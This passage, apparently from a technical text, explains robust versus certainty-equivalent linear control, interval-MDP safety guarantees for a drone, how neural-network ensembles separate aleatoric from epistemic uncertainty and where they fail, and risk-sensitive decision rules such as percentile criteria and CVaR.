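Doyle's counterexample shows the risk of treating model error as noise. An engineer who distrusts the model might design the filter for more noise, but in this example a larger $\sigma$ reduces the margin. Doyle suggested, however, that artificial noise of a suitable form could make a design more robust. The counterexample shows that being optimal for the noise doesn't guarantee any tolerance of model error, so engineers have to check the margins of each design. It doesn't show that LQG designs are usually fragile.

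### Designing for the estimated error

A safety margin is useful only if it is larger than the actual model error. In *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) estimate this error from data. They run $N$ experiments with random inputs, fit $\hat A$ and $\hat B$ by least squares, bound their errors by $\epsilon_A$ and $\epsilon_B$, and compute a controller for all systems within those bounds.

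With $n$ state variables, $p$ inputs and an allowed error probability $\delta$, the bound for $B$ is

$$\|\hat B - B\| \le 16\,\frac{\sigma_w}{\sigma_u}\sqrt{\frac{(n+2p)\ln(36/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the noise and of the random inputs. The bound shrinks with the square root of $N$, as Hoeffding intervals do, but its constant is very large. If the robot's noise and inputs are equally strong, it needs about 500,000 experiments to bound the error in $b$ by 0.1 at 95% confidence. An ordinary 95% confidence interval would need about 400.

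Dean and colleagues therefore propose a bootstrap. They simulate many new data sets from the fitted model, re-estimate the matrices from each one, and use a high percentile of the resulting errors as the bound. These bounds are tighter but hold only approximately, so Dean and colleagues suggest using the proven bounds for mission-critical systems.

The design step optimizes the system's response to disturbances instead of $K$, which makes the main calculation a convex problem. The small-gain condition is one of the constraints, so any feasible solution, even a suboptimal one, stabilizes every system in the set.

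To bound the cost of this caution, let $K_\star$ be the optimal controller for the true system and define

$$\zeta = (\epsilon_A + \epsilon_B\|K_\star\|)\,\big\|(zI - A - BK_\star)^{-1}\big\|_\infty.$$

If $\zeta$ is at most 1/5, the controller's cost, measured as the square root of the long-run average, exceeds the optimum by a fraction of at most $5\zeta$. Halving the errors therefore halves this bound. At $\zeta = 1/5$ the bound is weak, because it allows twice the optimal cost.

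The result assumes that the system has linear dynamics that don't change over time, that the noise is Gaussian, that the agent observes the full state, and that some controller can stabilize the system. The data bound also requires independent experiments that each start from rest. In simulations, a controller based on the estimates alone was often unstable even with abundant data, while the robust design found a stabilizing controller from few observations.

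### Using the estimate as if it were exact

The simpler alternative, called certainty equivalence, is to design the controller for the nominal model. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that once the error $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the excess cost of this controller is at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$.

The square appears because the cost is flat near its minimum. A model error of size $\varepsilon$ changes the controller by an amount roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$, and a small change to an optimal controller raises the cost roughly in proportion to the square of that change.

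The robot example covers both small errors and larger ones. If the robot's cost is the average of $x^2 + 22.2u^2$, steering back by 0.3 times the distance is optimal for the true $a$ of 1.1. The table gives my calculations for estimates of $a$ that are too low, with $b$ known exactly.

| Estimate of $a$ | Error | Steering gain | Factor per step in the true system | Excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
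| 1.075 | 0.025 | 0.270 | 0.830 | 1% |
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.859 | 5% |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.191 | 0.909 | 25% |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.119 | 0.981 | 329% |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.095 | 1.005 | No limit |

Each doubling of the error up to 0.1 multiplies the excess cost by four to five, close to the factor of four expected if the excess cost grows with the square of the error. Doubling the error again, to 0.2, multiplies the excess cost by 13, and at 0.25 the robot is unstable.

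The theorem covers only a small part of the range in which certainty equivalence works. For the robot, it requires an error below about 0.0015, while the theorem for the robust design covers errors of up to about 0.03 in both $a$ and $b$. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that their result needs a much smaller error than the robust design's, and conclude that robustness is important when the uncertainty is moderate. Their main bound also assumes that the inputs can move the system from any state to any other, while the robust design only needs the system to be stabilizable.

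They prove a similar result for LQG. This is consistent with Doyle's result, because the error their theorem tolerates depends on the particular system and can be arbitrarily small for systems like his.

### When robustness is worth its price

Since estimation errors usually shrink as $1/\sqrt N$, the bound on excess cost shrinks as $1/N$ for certainty equivalence and as $1/\sqrt N$ for the robust design. These are upper bounds, so a robust controller's actual excess cost can be lower. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) also gives an upper bound for robust control and conjectures that its leading term is tight, but does not prove a matching lower bound.

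Suppose the robot's estimate of $a$ is 0.85 with an error of at most 0.25, so the true value lies between 0.6 and 1.1. The controller with the lowest worst-case cost is the one that is optimal for 1.1. If the true value is 0.85, its cost is 54% higher than the optimum. If the true value is 1.1, this controller is optimal, while certainty equivalence makes the robot unstable. Accepting the 54% increase is reasonable because it avoids this instability.

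If more data cut the possible error to 0.125, the choice of controller matters less. The robust controller's cost is then 9% higher than necessary if the estimate is right, and the certainty-equivalent controller's cost is 14% higher than necessary if the true value is at the top of the range. Both controllers are stable across the whole range.

An engineer can use the small-gain condition to tell these cases apart without knowing the true system. For the estimate of 0.85, the certainty-equivalent controller gives a closed-loop factor of 0.755, so the loop amplifies disturbances by a factor of up to 4.1. With an error of 0.25, the product of the error and this amplification is just over 1, and the controller fails the condition. With an error of 0.125, it passes easily. One of the two robust designs that Dean and colleagues tested switches automatically. It minimizes the nominal model's cost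 subject to a robust stability constraint, and when the error is small enough that the constraint has no effect, the result is the certainty-equivalent controller.

Results from 2025 and 2026 support this division. *Domain Randomization* gives an example that weights control effort 1,000 times as heavily as deviations. The certainty-equivalent controller has a gain of only 0.0424 and fails to stabilize the true system, while robust control succeeds with any uncertainty set between 0.3 and 1.8 that contains the true $a$. With this much weight on control effort, the optimal controller uses so little of it that the system stays close to instability.

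*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (2026) extends the square rule to cost functions that ignore some deviations, and gives an explicit limit on how large the error can be for the rule to hold. But the limit depends on properties of the true system, so an engineer who has only estimates can't calculate it exactly.

The starting point matters most for an agent that learns while it operates. Under certainty equivalence with gradually decreasing exploration, regret over $T$ steps grows in proportion to about $\sqrt T$, the best possible rate. But *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) points out that existing methods of this type need either an initial stabilizing controller or extremely small initial errors. It proposes avoiding this requirement by adjusting the controller directly at first. Without such a method, robust design is a natural way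 to obtain the first controller, and the agent can switch to certainty equivalence once the data are good enough.

### From continuous dynamics to an interval MDP

Stability and a low average cost don't guarantee that a robot reaches its goal without hitting a wall. Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compute a lower bound on that probability by turning the continuous system into an interval MDP. Their main example is a drone with random wind and a mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg. Weather data can show how likely each wind is, but nothing shows how likely each mass is, so they give the mass a range without probabilities. The method works as follows:

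1. Divide the safe part of the state space into regions. Each region becomes a state of the MDP, and one extra state represents everything outside.
2. Give each action a target set. The action is available in a region if, with the nominal mass and no wind, some permitted input takes the drone from any point in the region into the target set.
3. Draw samples of the noise. Each sample shifts the target set to where the drone could end up under that noise.
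4. Enlarge each shifted set by every error that the unknown mass could cause, and enclose the result in a box.
5. For each region, count the boxes that lie entirely inside it and the boxes that at least touch it. The first count gives a lower bound on the transition probability and the second an upper bound, after an allowance for sampling error.
6. Solve the interval MDP with robust value iteration.
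7. During operation, find the region that contains the current state, look up its action, and compute an input that would bring the nominal system as close as possible to the center of the target set.

Suppose that out of 20,000 boxes, 14,000 lie inside a region and another 2,000 cross its border. The counts alone give an interval of [0.70, 0.80]. With 480 regions, 480 actions and 99% confidence in the whole model, the allowance for sampling error widens it to about [0.68, 0.82]. More noise samples would reduce that allowance, but not the gap between 0.70 and 0.80, which comes from the unknown mass and the size of the target set. To narrow that gap, an engineer has to weigh the drone or use smaller sets.

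With the chosen confidence, the true probability of success is at least the robust value for every mass in the range. The confidence level covers only the noise samples. If the range comes from data, as in the procedure of Dean and colleagues, the engineer also has to allow for the chance that the range misses the true mass. As with other linked errors, the interval MDP is too cautious, because it allows the drone's mass to differ between regions.

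### Benchmarks and limits of scale

In the drone test, the drone had to reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. Badings and colleagues set the noise close to zero to isolate the effect of the unknown mass, and compared their method with one that assumed a mass of exactly 1 kg. They called a controller unsafe if its success rate in simulation was below the rate guaranteed by its interval MDP.

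Their controllers were safe from every starting state, even for masses well outside the assumed range. At the ends of the range, the controllers that ignored the uncertainty were unsafe from 6% of the starting states. This figure measures how often the guarantee failed at those masses and isn't an accident rate. A given force changes the speed of a 0.75 kg drone by a third more than that of a 1 kg drone, and in simulated flights at 0.75 kg, the controller that ignored the uncertainty let the drone leave the safe set. A second test with an additional unknown coefficient gave similar results.

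In one of two other benchmarks, a controller doses an anesthetic for a patient. The model of the patient's response has three continuous state variables, 8,000 regions, and three parameters that are uncertain by 10%. The method found a controller that keeps the concentrations within safe limits for 20 steps, unless one of them starts too high.

The other benchmark is a building whose five rooms must stay within 2.5 °C of 21 °C for five hours. The radiators' heat output is uncertain by 10% according to the main text and 20% according to the appendix. The room and radiator temperatures make up ten state variables, far too many to divide into regions directly. With the coarsest grid, one room needs 375 regions, two need about 140,000 and five need more than seven trillion. Even the two-room version ran out of memory on a computer with 64 GB.

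Badings and colleagues therefore solved each room separately and treated heat from neighboring rooms as an unknown disturbance, assuming a temperature difference of up to 5 °C. The amount of computation then grows only in proportion to the number of rooms. However, this approach is more cautious, because the planner has to allow for the worst neighboring temperatures at every step.

Finer grids gave better guarantees but took longer. For one room, the time rose from under 6 seconds with 375 regions to about 8 minutes with 7,000. The largest model had 82 million transitions. Leaving out the uncertainty about the radiators reduced this to 52 million, and the time to 5 minutes. At this size, allowing for unknown parameters requires much less extra computation than adding another state variable.

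The method also requires linear dynamics. Badings and colleagues suggest approximating a nonlinear system by a linear one and treating the approximation error as another bounded disturbance, but this works only with a valid bound on that error. For learned nonlinear dynamics, Gaussian processes can provide such a bound under additional assumptions.

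## Separating the two kinds in neural network models

Neural networks can learn dynamics that no linear model fits, including dynamics that the agent observes only through a camera. But the methods for MDPs and linear systems don't measure a network's epistemic uncertainty. A network rarely receives the same input twice, so there are no useful visit counts for Hoeffding's inequality, and it may have millions of weights, far too many for the matrix bounds of robust control. Engineers therefore usually train several networks on the same data and estimate epistemic uncertainty from how much their predictions differ.

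### Probabilistic ensembles

In a probabilistic ensemble, each network $i$ predicts the next state as a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, show how the variance of the combined prediction splits into two parts:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \sigma_i^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} (\mu_i - \mu_*)^2}_{\text{epistemic}},$$

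where $M$ is the number of networks and $\mu_*$ is the average of their means.

Suppose three networks predict how far the delivery robot slides when it brakes on a smooth floor. Their means are 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 meters, and each predicts a variance of 0.04 (a standard deviation of 20 cm). The aleatoric part is the average of the predicted variances, 0.04. The epistemic part is the variance of the means. They differ from their average of 1.2 by 0.2, 0 and 0.2, so their variance is $(0.04 + 0 + 0.04)/3$, or about 0.027. If more data brought all three means to 1.2, the epistemic part would fall to zero and the aleatoric part would still be 0.04.

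Three networks give only a rough estimate of the spread. Even if their means were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance would be as large as the true variance. With five networks, a common number in experiments, it would still be about 70% of the true variance.

The training data contain outcomes but no variances, so each network has to learn its variance indirectly. For an outcome $y$, the usual loss is

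$$\frac{\log \sigma_i^2}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu_i)^2}{2\sigma_i^2}.$$

A large predicted variance reduces the penalty for a wrong mean but increases the logarithm. The loss is lowest when $\sigma_i^2$ equals the average squared distance between the outcomes and $\mu_i$. That average equals the noise variance only if $\mu_i$ is correct.

### Disagreement relative to noise

The usual measure for networks that predict categories is the information formula from the discussion of definitions. The epistemic part is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If three networks put the probability of a slip at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit and the individual predictions have an average entropy of 0.65 bits, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0.35 bits. This difference is also called the Jensen–Shannon divergence.

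*Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) describes an agent that uses this divergence to plan its way towards situations in which its networks disagree, instead of waiting to come across them. In continuous environments the divergence is intractable, so the method replaces ordinary entropy with Rényi's quadratic entropy, $H_2(p) = -\ln\int p(x)^2\,dx$. The result is the Jensen–Rényi divergence:

$$D = H_2\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_i p_i\Big) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_i H_2(p_i).$$

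This is easy to compute for normal distributions, because the integral of the product of two of them has a simple formula. If all the networks predict the same variance $\sigma^2$ for a single quantity, the divergence is

$$D = -\ln\Big[\frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i,j} e^{-(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2/4\sigma^2}\Big].$$

The table compares it with the variance of the means for several predictions of the braking distance.

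| Means (m) | Noise variance | Variance of the means | Jensen–Rényi divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.03 |
| 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.04 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 | 0.0004 | 0.027 | 1.10 |
| 1, 3, 5 | 0.04 | 2.7 | 1.10 |

The divergence measures disagreement relative to the noise, which suits exploration, because one trial on a floor with very variable braking distances gives little evidence about which network is right. But a robot braking in front of a wall needs the difference between the predicted means in meters. With equal variances, the divergence can't exceed $\ln M$ for $M$ networks, or 1.10 for three, so once the noise is small it is almost the same for means 20 cm apart as for means 2 m apart.

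Ensembles also take a lot of computation. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) compares this kind of exploration with an alternative that doesn't need an ensemble. The ensemble did better than the alternative when it had 16 or more networks, but worse when it had only a few. A network that processes camera images often takes up a whole graphics processor during training, so an ensemble of 16 may need 16 processors.

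### Single-network alternatives

Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through a single network several times, randomly switching off some of its activations each time, and treats the results like the predictions of different networks. *Active Exploration in Bayesian Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation* (2024) computes its exploration reward the same way whether the predictions come from dropout or an ensemble.

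An evidential network needs only one pass. It outputs a distribution over possible means and variances instead of a single mean and variance. One version, the posterior network, estimates the density of the training data around an input and converts it into an amount of evidence $n$. It then averages the network's prediction with a deliberately vague starting assumption, using weights $n$ and 1. Far from the training data, $n$ is close to zero, so the vague assumption dominates. The updating rule for intervals used similar weights, but its $n$ came from real trials, whereas here a neural network estimates it.

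### Tests of the separation

Aleatoric estimates should increase with the noise in the data, while epistemic estimates should be higher where training data is scarce. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori trained models on 1,000 points along the curve $x \sin x$, with inputs from 0 to 10 and noise that increased with $x$, then tested them on inputs up to 15. Beyond 10, an ensemble of five networks predicted a constant level of noise, although the true standard deviation is about 50% larger at 15 than at 10. Dropout overestimated epistemic uncertainty on the training data.

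Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori also trained networks to recognize emotions in photographs of faces, each labeled by ten people. For the photographs with the most disagreement among labelers, Flipout, a method that draws the network's weights from a learned distribution, gave no epistemic uncertainty. The aleatoric estimates mostly resembled the spread of the human labels. The epistemic estimates varied much more between methods, even though the underlying networks were almost identical. They judged ensembles best overall, but based this on plots of one curve and on five photographs.

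Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) ran a much larger test in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They reimplemented 19 methods and evaluated 18 of them on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. For the twelve methods that allow the entropy-based split, they ranked the test images by estimated aleatoric uncertainty and again by estimated epistemic uncertainty. The rank correlation between the two was between 0.78 and 0.99, where 1 means identical rankings. Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous photographs than clear ones, so networks have higher epistemic uncertainty about the ambiguous ones. But Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this could explain a correlation of at most 0.45.

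They also compared the methods with outside evidence. For aleatoric uncertainty, they used the disagreement among people who had labeled the same photograph. Almost all methods' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with this disagreement. For epistemic uncertainty, they tested whether a method gave higher scores to slightly corrupted photographs than to the originals. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image lies from the training data in the network's internal representation, did this best. Its scores were unrelated to the human disagreement, as purely epistemic estimates should be. When they paired it with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15.

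The pairing suggests that two separate estimators may work better than one formula that divides a single prediction. However, the Mahalanobis method had an advantage in this test because only it was trained on corruptions of the same severity. The advantage vanished at the next severity level.

### Errors that all the networks share

Since then, researchers have worked out several reasons for such failures. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, begin with bias, the part of the error that remains when we average over many training runs and data sets. If the true mean is $f(x)$, the true noise variance is $\sigma^2(x)$ and a network predicts the mean $\hat f(x)$, the variance it learns has the expected value

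$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2(x)] = \sigma^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\hat f(x)\big)^2.$$

Suppose the robot slides 1.5 m on average, with a noise variance of 0.04, but all three networks predict 1.2 m. Each network will learn a variance of $0.04 + 0.3^2 = 0.13$. Because the networks agree, the epistemic estimate is zero, and the method attributes the whole 0.13 to noise. Only 0.04 of it is noise, and the other 0.09 comes from an error that a better model could remove.

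The total of 0.13 is correct for one stop. But the error doesn't average out over many stops, just as in the building whose floor is always wet or always dry, so the average of 100 stops will be close to 1.5 m instead of 1.2 m.

The networks in an ensemble can share a bias because engineers usually train them the same way. Most training methods include regularization, which keeps a network from fitting every random fluctuation in the data but also smooths out real detail. Jiménez and colleagues showed this with a simulated curve that changes quickly and has little noise on the left, and is smooth but noisy on the right. On the left, the ensemble missed the curve's shape, overstated the noise and gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

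Because the data came from a simulation, they could also measure how much predictions vary with the training data and starting weights. They generated 20 new data sets of the same size and trained 10 networks with different random starting weights on each. With 100 training points, the variance across all 200 networks averaged 0.041, but the ensemble's epistemic estimate averaged 0.007. The ensemble's average bias was 0.147, and the square of that bias is about three times the epistemic estimate. With 500 points, the variance was 0.013 and the ensemble's estimate was 0.004.

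The ensemble's estimate is too low even without the bias, because its networks all train on the same data. Their disagreement shows how predictions change with the random elements of training, such as the starting weights, but not how they would change with a different sample of data. Training each network on a random resample should help, but in this test it lowered the estimate further, to 0.006 with 100 points.

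Jiménez and colleagues advise users in safety-critical applications to check for bias separately and to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds. Treating them as lower bounds seems right for ensembles, but not for every method they tested. With 100 points, two Bayesian methods, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the Laplace approximation, gave epistemic variances of 2.1 and 4.2, about 50 and 100 times the measured variance.

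### What the disagreement measures

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a more favorable account of ensembles. They first show that, for large data sets with two possible outcomes, the epistemic term of the information formula is approximately the variance of the predicted probability divided by $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the true probability. For a success rate estimated from $n$ trials, that variance is $p(1-p)/n$, so the term is $1/(2n)$ nats. For the robot's two routes, this gives 0.036 bits after 20 trials and 0.0004 bits after 2,000, close to the values in the earlier section.

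They then prove that an ensemble can estimate this term correctly for large data sets if every network trains on a randomly reweighted version of the data. The estimate splits exactly into a part from the reweighting and a part from the randomness of training. An ordinary ensemble captures roughly the training part. Jain and Bates measured both parts on four classification tasks. The last column of the table is the ensemble's estimate divided by the sum of the two parts.

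| Task | Data part ÷ training part | Ensemble ÷ training part | Share captured by the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.21 | 0.94 | 78% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 61% |
| ISIC (skin lesions) | 0.55 | 0.83 | 54% |
| AG News (news articles) | 0.42 | 0.88 | 62% |

By this measure, an ordinary ensemble captures more than half of the epistemic uncertainty, while in Jiménez and colleagues' simulation it captured about a sixth of the variance with 100 points and a third with 500. One likely reason is data set size, since the choice of points matters more when there are few of them. But the skin-lesion task had only 900 images, and the two studies also differed in their measures and in how they varied the data. Jain and Bates's proof assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the true probabilities, so their total doesn't include bias either.

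Jain and Bates conclude that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. This is sensible advice for improving predictions, but it makes disagreement harder to use as a warning. Averaging ten networks divides the variance due to randomness in training by ten. An agent that plans with the average therefore avoids most of the error that disagreement measures, but keeps all of the bias that the networks share.

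### Two ways to get the wrong number

Young proves that an ensemble's disagreement can be far too small or far too large, depending on how the networks train. The proof that it can be too small uses the example in which a hidden bit determines the label in a region without training data. It applies to networks that learn from many simulated data sets, each with its own hidden bit. The best prediction for such a label is always 50%, and with enough training every network predicts 50%, so the networks agree completely about a label they can't predict.

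In Young's experiment, 10% of the labels differed from the hidden bit, so the true epistemic term was 0.368. The estimate from eight small networks fell from 0.231 early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The estimate would have been correct if half the networks had predicted 10% and the other half 90%, but the training loss penalizes such predictions because half of them are badly wrong.

The proof that disagreement can also be too large covers linear models that have more weights than data points and fit the data exactly, which is closer to an ordinary ensemble. Training changes the weights only in directions that affect the predictions on the training data. In all other directions, the weights keep their random starting values. If these have a standard deviation of $\alpha$, the variance of the ensemble's predictions at a new input $x$ is

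$$\alpha^2\,\|P x\|^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of the input about which the data contain no information. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\tau$, the correct variance is $\tau^2\|Px\|^2$. The ensemble's estimate is therefore wrong by a factor of $(\alpha/\tau)^2$. With starting values ten times too small, it is a hundredth of the correct variance, and with starting values ten times too large, it is a hundred times the correct variance.

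Young tested the formula with 256 models, each with 60 weights and 20 data points. As $\alpha$ varied by a factor of about 300, the measured variance differed from the formula's value by a median of 1.9%. Engineers choose $\alpha$ to make training work well, so it would match $\tau$ only by accident. Real ensembles fall somewhere between these two cases, and the theorems don't give the size of the error for any particular ensemble.

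### Agents and world models

The two kinds of uncertainty are even harder to separate in an agent, because its actions determine which inputs it receives. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, added four methods of estimating uncertainty to an agent that learns the value of each action without a model of its environment. They trained the agent on three simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart.

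Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped the agent learn. With an ensemble, the agent can pick one network at random and take the action that network rates highest, which leads it to try actions whose value is uncertain. It can also sample from the predicted noise, which leads it to actions with unpredictable results. For the three methods that estimate both kinds of uncertainty (ensembles, dropout and posterior networks), the agent learned much faster and performed better on altered versions of the tasks when it sampled from the epistemic part.

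When Charpentier and colleagues replaced the agent's observations with random noise, ensembles and dropout gave almost the same epistemic estimates as on the normal task. Posterior networks and deep kernel learning, which both respond to distance from the training data, detected the noise reliably. Only the posterior network's epistemic estimate decreased during training. An ensemble can therefore be good enough to guide exploration and still fail to detect broken sensors.

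World models can lose the warning in another way. Planning with such a model involves feeding its predictions back into it, often for dozens of steps. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht et al., 2026) studied the recurrent state space model, the basis of the well-known Dreamer family of agents. This model compresses camera images into an internal state and predicts how that state will change with the agent's actions. The agent then practices on these predictions without new images.

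Berger and colleagues trained the model five times on each of four simulated tasks, including making a two-legged figure run. For each run, they trained five more networks to predict the next internal state and measured their disagreement over 50-step sequences. When a sequence began in an unfamiliar state, the model's predictions tended to drift back towards states that were common in training. The networks make similar predictions for those states, so the disagreement fell, although the predicted motion still differed from what the same actions would cause.

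Suppose the delivery robot uses a world model of this type to evaluate a plan to drive onto the loading ramp. The predicted images might start with the ramp and turn into the familiar level corridor after a few steps. The networks' predictions would agree about the corridor while the real robot was tipping over. If the robot usually earns a high reward in the corridor, the model would also predict a high reward for the plan. Berger and colleagues observed such overestimates of reward in their tests.

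For comparison, Berger and colleagues examined an ensemble that predicts physical quantities, such as joint positions, instead of an internal state learned from images. On a similar running task, its predictions became unstable in unfamiliar situations and disagreement among its members stayed high, so the disagreement still indicated that the situations were unfamiliar. This comparison and the evidence for the drift come from two-dimensional plots of selected sequences, and they describe both as observations rather than definitive findings.

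They also used the ensemble's disagreement to choose the unfamiliar starting states, so disagreement was high at the start. A planner could therefore reject a sequence at the first strong disagreement, but low disagreement later in the sequence is not evidence that the prediction has become accurate again. This matters for robot safety filters, some of which use ensemble disagreement to decide when to override the robot's policy.

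### Ranking inputs and bounding errors

Many of the results that favor ensembles concern how well they rank inputs by uncertainty. An ensemble that gives higher uncertainty scores to less familiar inputs is useful for choosing what to explore or which cases to send to a human, even if the scores are far too low. Among the methods in the ImageNet benchmark that predict a distribution over possible class probabilities, a type of ensemble that needs little compute was the best at detecting corrupted photographs. However, it achieved this with a different summary of its predictions from the epistemic term of the entropy formula, and with that term it did no better than an ordinary classifier.

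Even Young's linear example supports using ensembles to rank inputs. The factor $(\alpha/\tau)^2$ is the same for every input, so the ensemble ranks all inputs correctly even though its estimates may be a hundred times too small. Jain and Bates found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.96 between an ordinary ensemble's estimates and the training part of their more complete estimate.

A safety margin needs a bound on the error. Suppose an engineer uses the range of the three means, from 1.0 to 1.4 m, as the uncertainty set for the robot's average braking distance. The true value lies outside this range only if all the networks err in the same direction. If each network were equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the others, the probability of this would be 25% with three networks, 6% with five and 0.2% with ten. The set would then have a known coverage, like that of an interval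 from counts.

This calculation is invalid if the networks share a bias. If their means are normally distributed around a value that is off by 1.5 times their standard deviation, the range misses the true value 71% of the time with five networks and 50% of the time with ten. Such a bias is realistic, since the ensemble's average bias in the simulation of Jiménez and colleagues was 1.6 to 1.8 times the square root of its average epistemic variance.

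Rescaling the estimates can correct some of these errors. Heiss and colleagues adjust a trained ensemble of classifiers with two constants. One adjusts the confidence of each network's prediction, and the other adjusts how much the networks disagree. They choose the constants that maximize the probability the ensemble assigns to the correct answers on held-out data. On text classification tasks, this lowered the prediction loss by up to 15% compared with existing calibration methods, and a corrected ensemble of five networks could outperform a conventionally calibrated ensemble of up to 50.

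A constant of this kind could correct the scale in Young's linear example, but it would not help when the networks agree completely, because zero disagreement multiplied by any constant is still zero. It also cannot make the epistemic part include a bias that the networks share. The constants also depend on the held-out data, and the robot's held-out data would include no trips on the ramp.

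## Decision rules for risk and for ignorance

An agent that has estimated its aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty still needs a rule for acting on them. The two can look identical at the first step of a long plan but lead to very different results.

Suppose a robot has a known 1% chance of failing at each step of a 100-step job. The chance that it fails during the job is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Now suppose that the failure rate per step is either 0 or 2%, with equal odds, and stays the same throughout the job. The chance of failing at the first step is still 1%, but the chance of failing within 100 steps is only 43%, because the robot never fails if the rate is 0 and fails with probability 87% if the rate is 2%.

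If 100 such robots do the job, they all share the same failure rate. With the known 1%, about 63 fail, rarely more than ten above or below that. With the unknown rate, either none fail or about 87 do. An operator who can tolerate losing 75 robots but not 80 would prefer the known 1%, even though more robots fail on average.

The operator can also learn the unknown rate. A single failure proves that it is 2%, and 100 steps without a failure lower the probability of the 2% rate from one half to 12%. So the operator could send one robot ahead and let the other 99 follow only if it gets through. This cuts the expected losses from 43 robots to 6, while the expected number of finished jobs falls only from 57 to 51. If the rate were known to be 1%, the first robot's result would not change the odds for the others.

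Some planners merge all the models into one by averaging their transition probabilities. Such a planner would use 1% at every step and predict 63% in both cases, which is too pessimistic for the unknown rate. Merging can also make a planner too optimistic. If a door is equally likely to be locked or to open on 20% of pushes, the merged model gives each push a 10% chance and predicts that 100 pushes will almost certainly open it. The true probability is one half. To average correctly, a planner has to calculate the value of the whole plan under each model and then average those values.

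### Four rules and three ways to deliver a parcel

Suppose the delivery robot earns 100 for each parcel that arrives and has three options. The long route succeeds 92% of the time, and we assume this rate is known exactly. A new tunnel is either clear, in which case the robot always gets through, or blocked, in which case it never does. The robot assigns a 95% probability to the tunnel being clear. A courier never fails but costs 20. The table shows the value of each option under four rules, one of them at two settings.

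| Rule | Long route | Tunnel | Courier | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over models | 92 | 95 | 80 | Tunnel |
| 10th percentile over models | 92 | 100 | 80 | Tunnel |
| 1st percentile over models | 92 | 0 | 80 | Long route |
| Average of the worst 10% of outcomes | 20 | 50 | 80 | Courier |
| Worst model | 92 | 0 | 80 | Long route |

**Averaging** is the standard Bayesian rule. If the agent's probabilities are right, no other rule gives a higher average reward. The objection is that, with little data, the 95% comes mostly from the starting assumption. An average can also hide the chance that a route misses its safety requirement. Under the equal-odds assumption, the short route from the first section has an average success probability of 0.91, but there is a 15% chance that its true rate is below the required 0.85.

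**The percentile criterion**, which Delage and Mannor proposed for MDPs in a 2010 paper on percentile optimization, addresses this. The agent computes each policy's expected value under each model and looks for the policy with the highest value that it can be, say, 95% sure of reaching. By this standard the short route is worth 0.79 and the long route 0.91. The confidence applies to the value of the plan, so the agent doesn't need to divide an allowed error among thousands of transitions. But the criterion ignores how low the value falls beyond the chosen percentile, and a small change in that percentile can reverse the choice of policy. For example, the tunnel's value drops from 100 to 0 as the percentile falls below 5%.

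This differs from value at risk, a common measure in finance, which is a percentile over outcomes. At the 10% level, the long route's value at risk is 100, because only 8% of trips fail.

**Conditional value at risk**, or CVaR, is the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. For a reward $X$, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_z \Big( z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - X, 0)\big] \Big).$$

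On the long route, the worst ten of every 100 trips are eight failures and two successes, so CVaR at the 10% level is 20. Unlike value at risk, CVaR accounts for how bad the rare outcomes are. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) note in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that banking regulators have adopted it as a gold standard.

CVaR does not depend on why an outcome is uncertain. A route with a known failure rate of 5% would have the same CVaR of 50 as the tunnel, although the robot could find out whether the tunnel is blocked but never which trips on the other route will fail. The difference appears only when the robot applies CVaR to many trips together, because chance variation averages out over the trips, while uncertainty about the tunnel affects all of them at once. Over 100 parcels, the CVaR of the average earnings is about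 87 for the long route, 80 for the courier and still 50 for a robot that commits to the tunnel.

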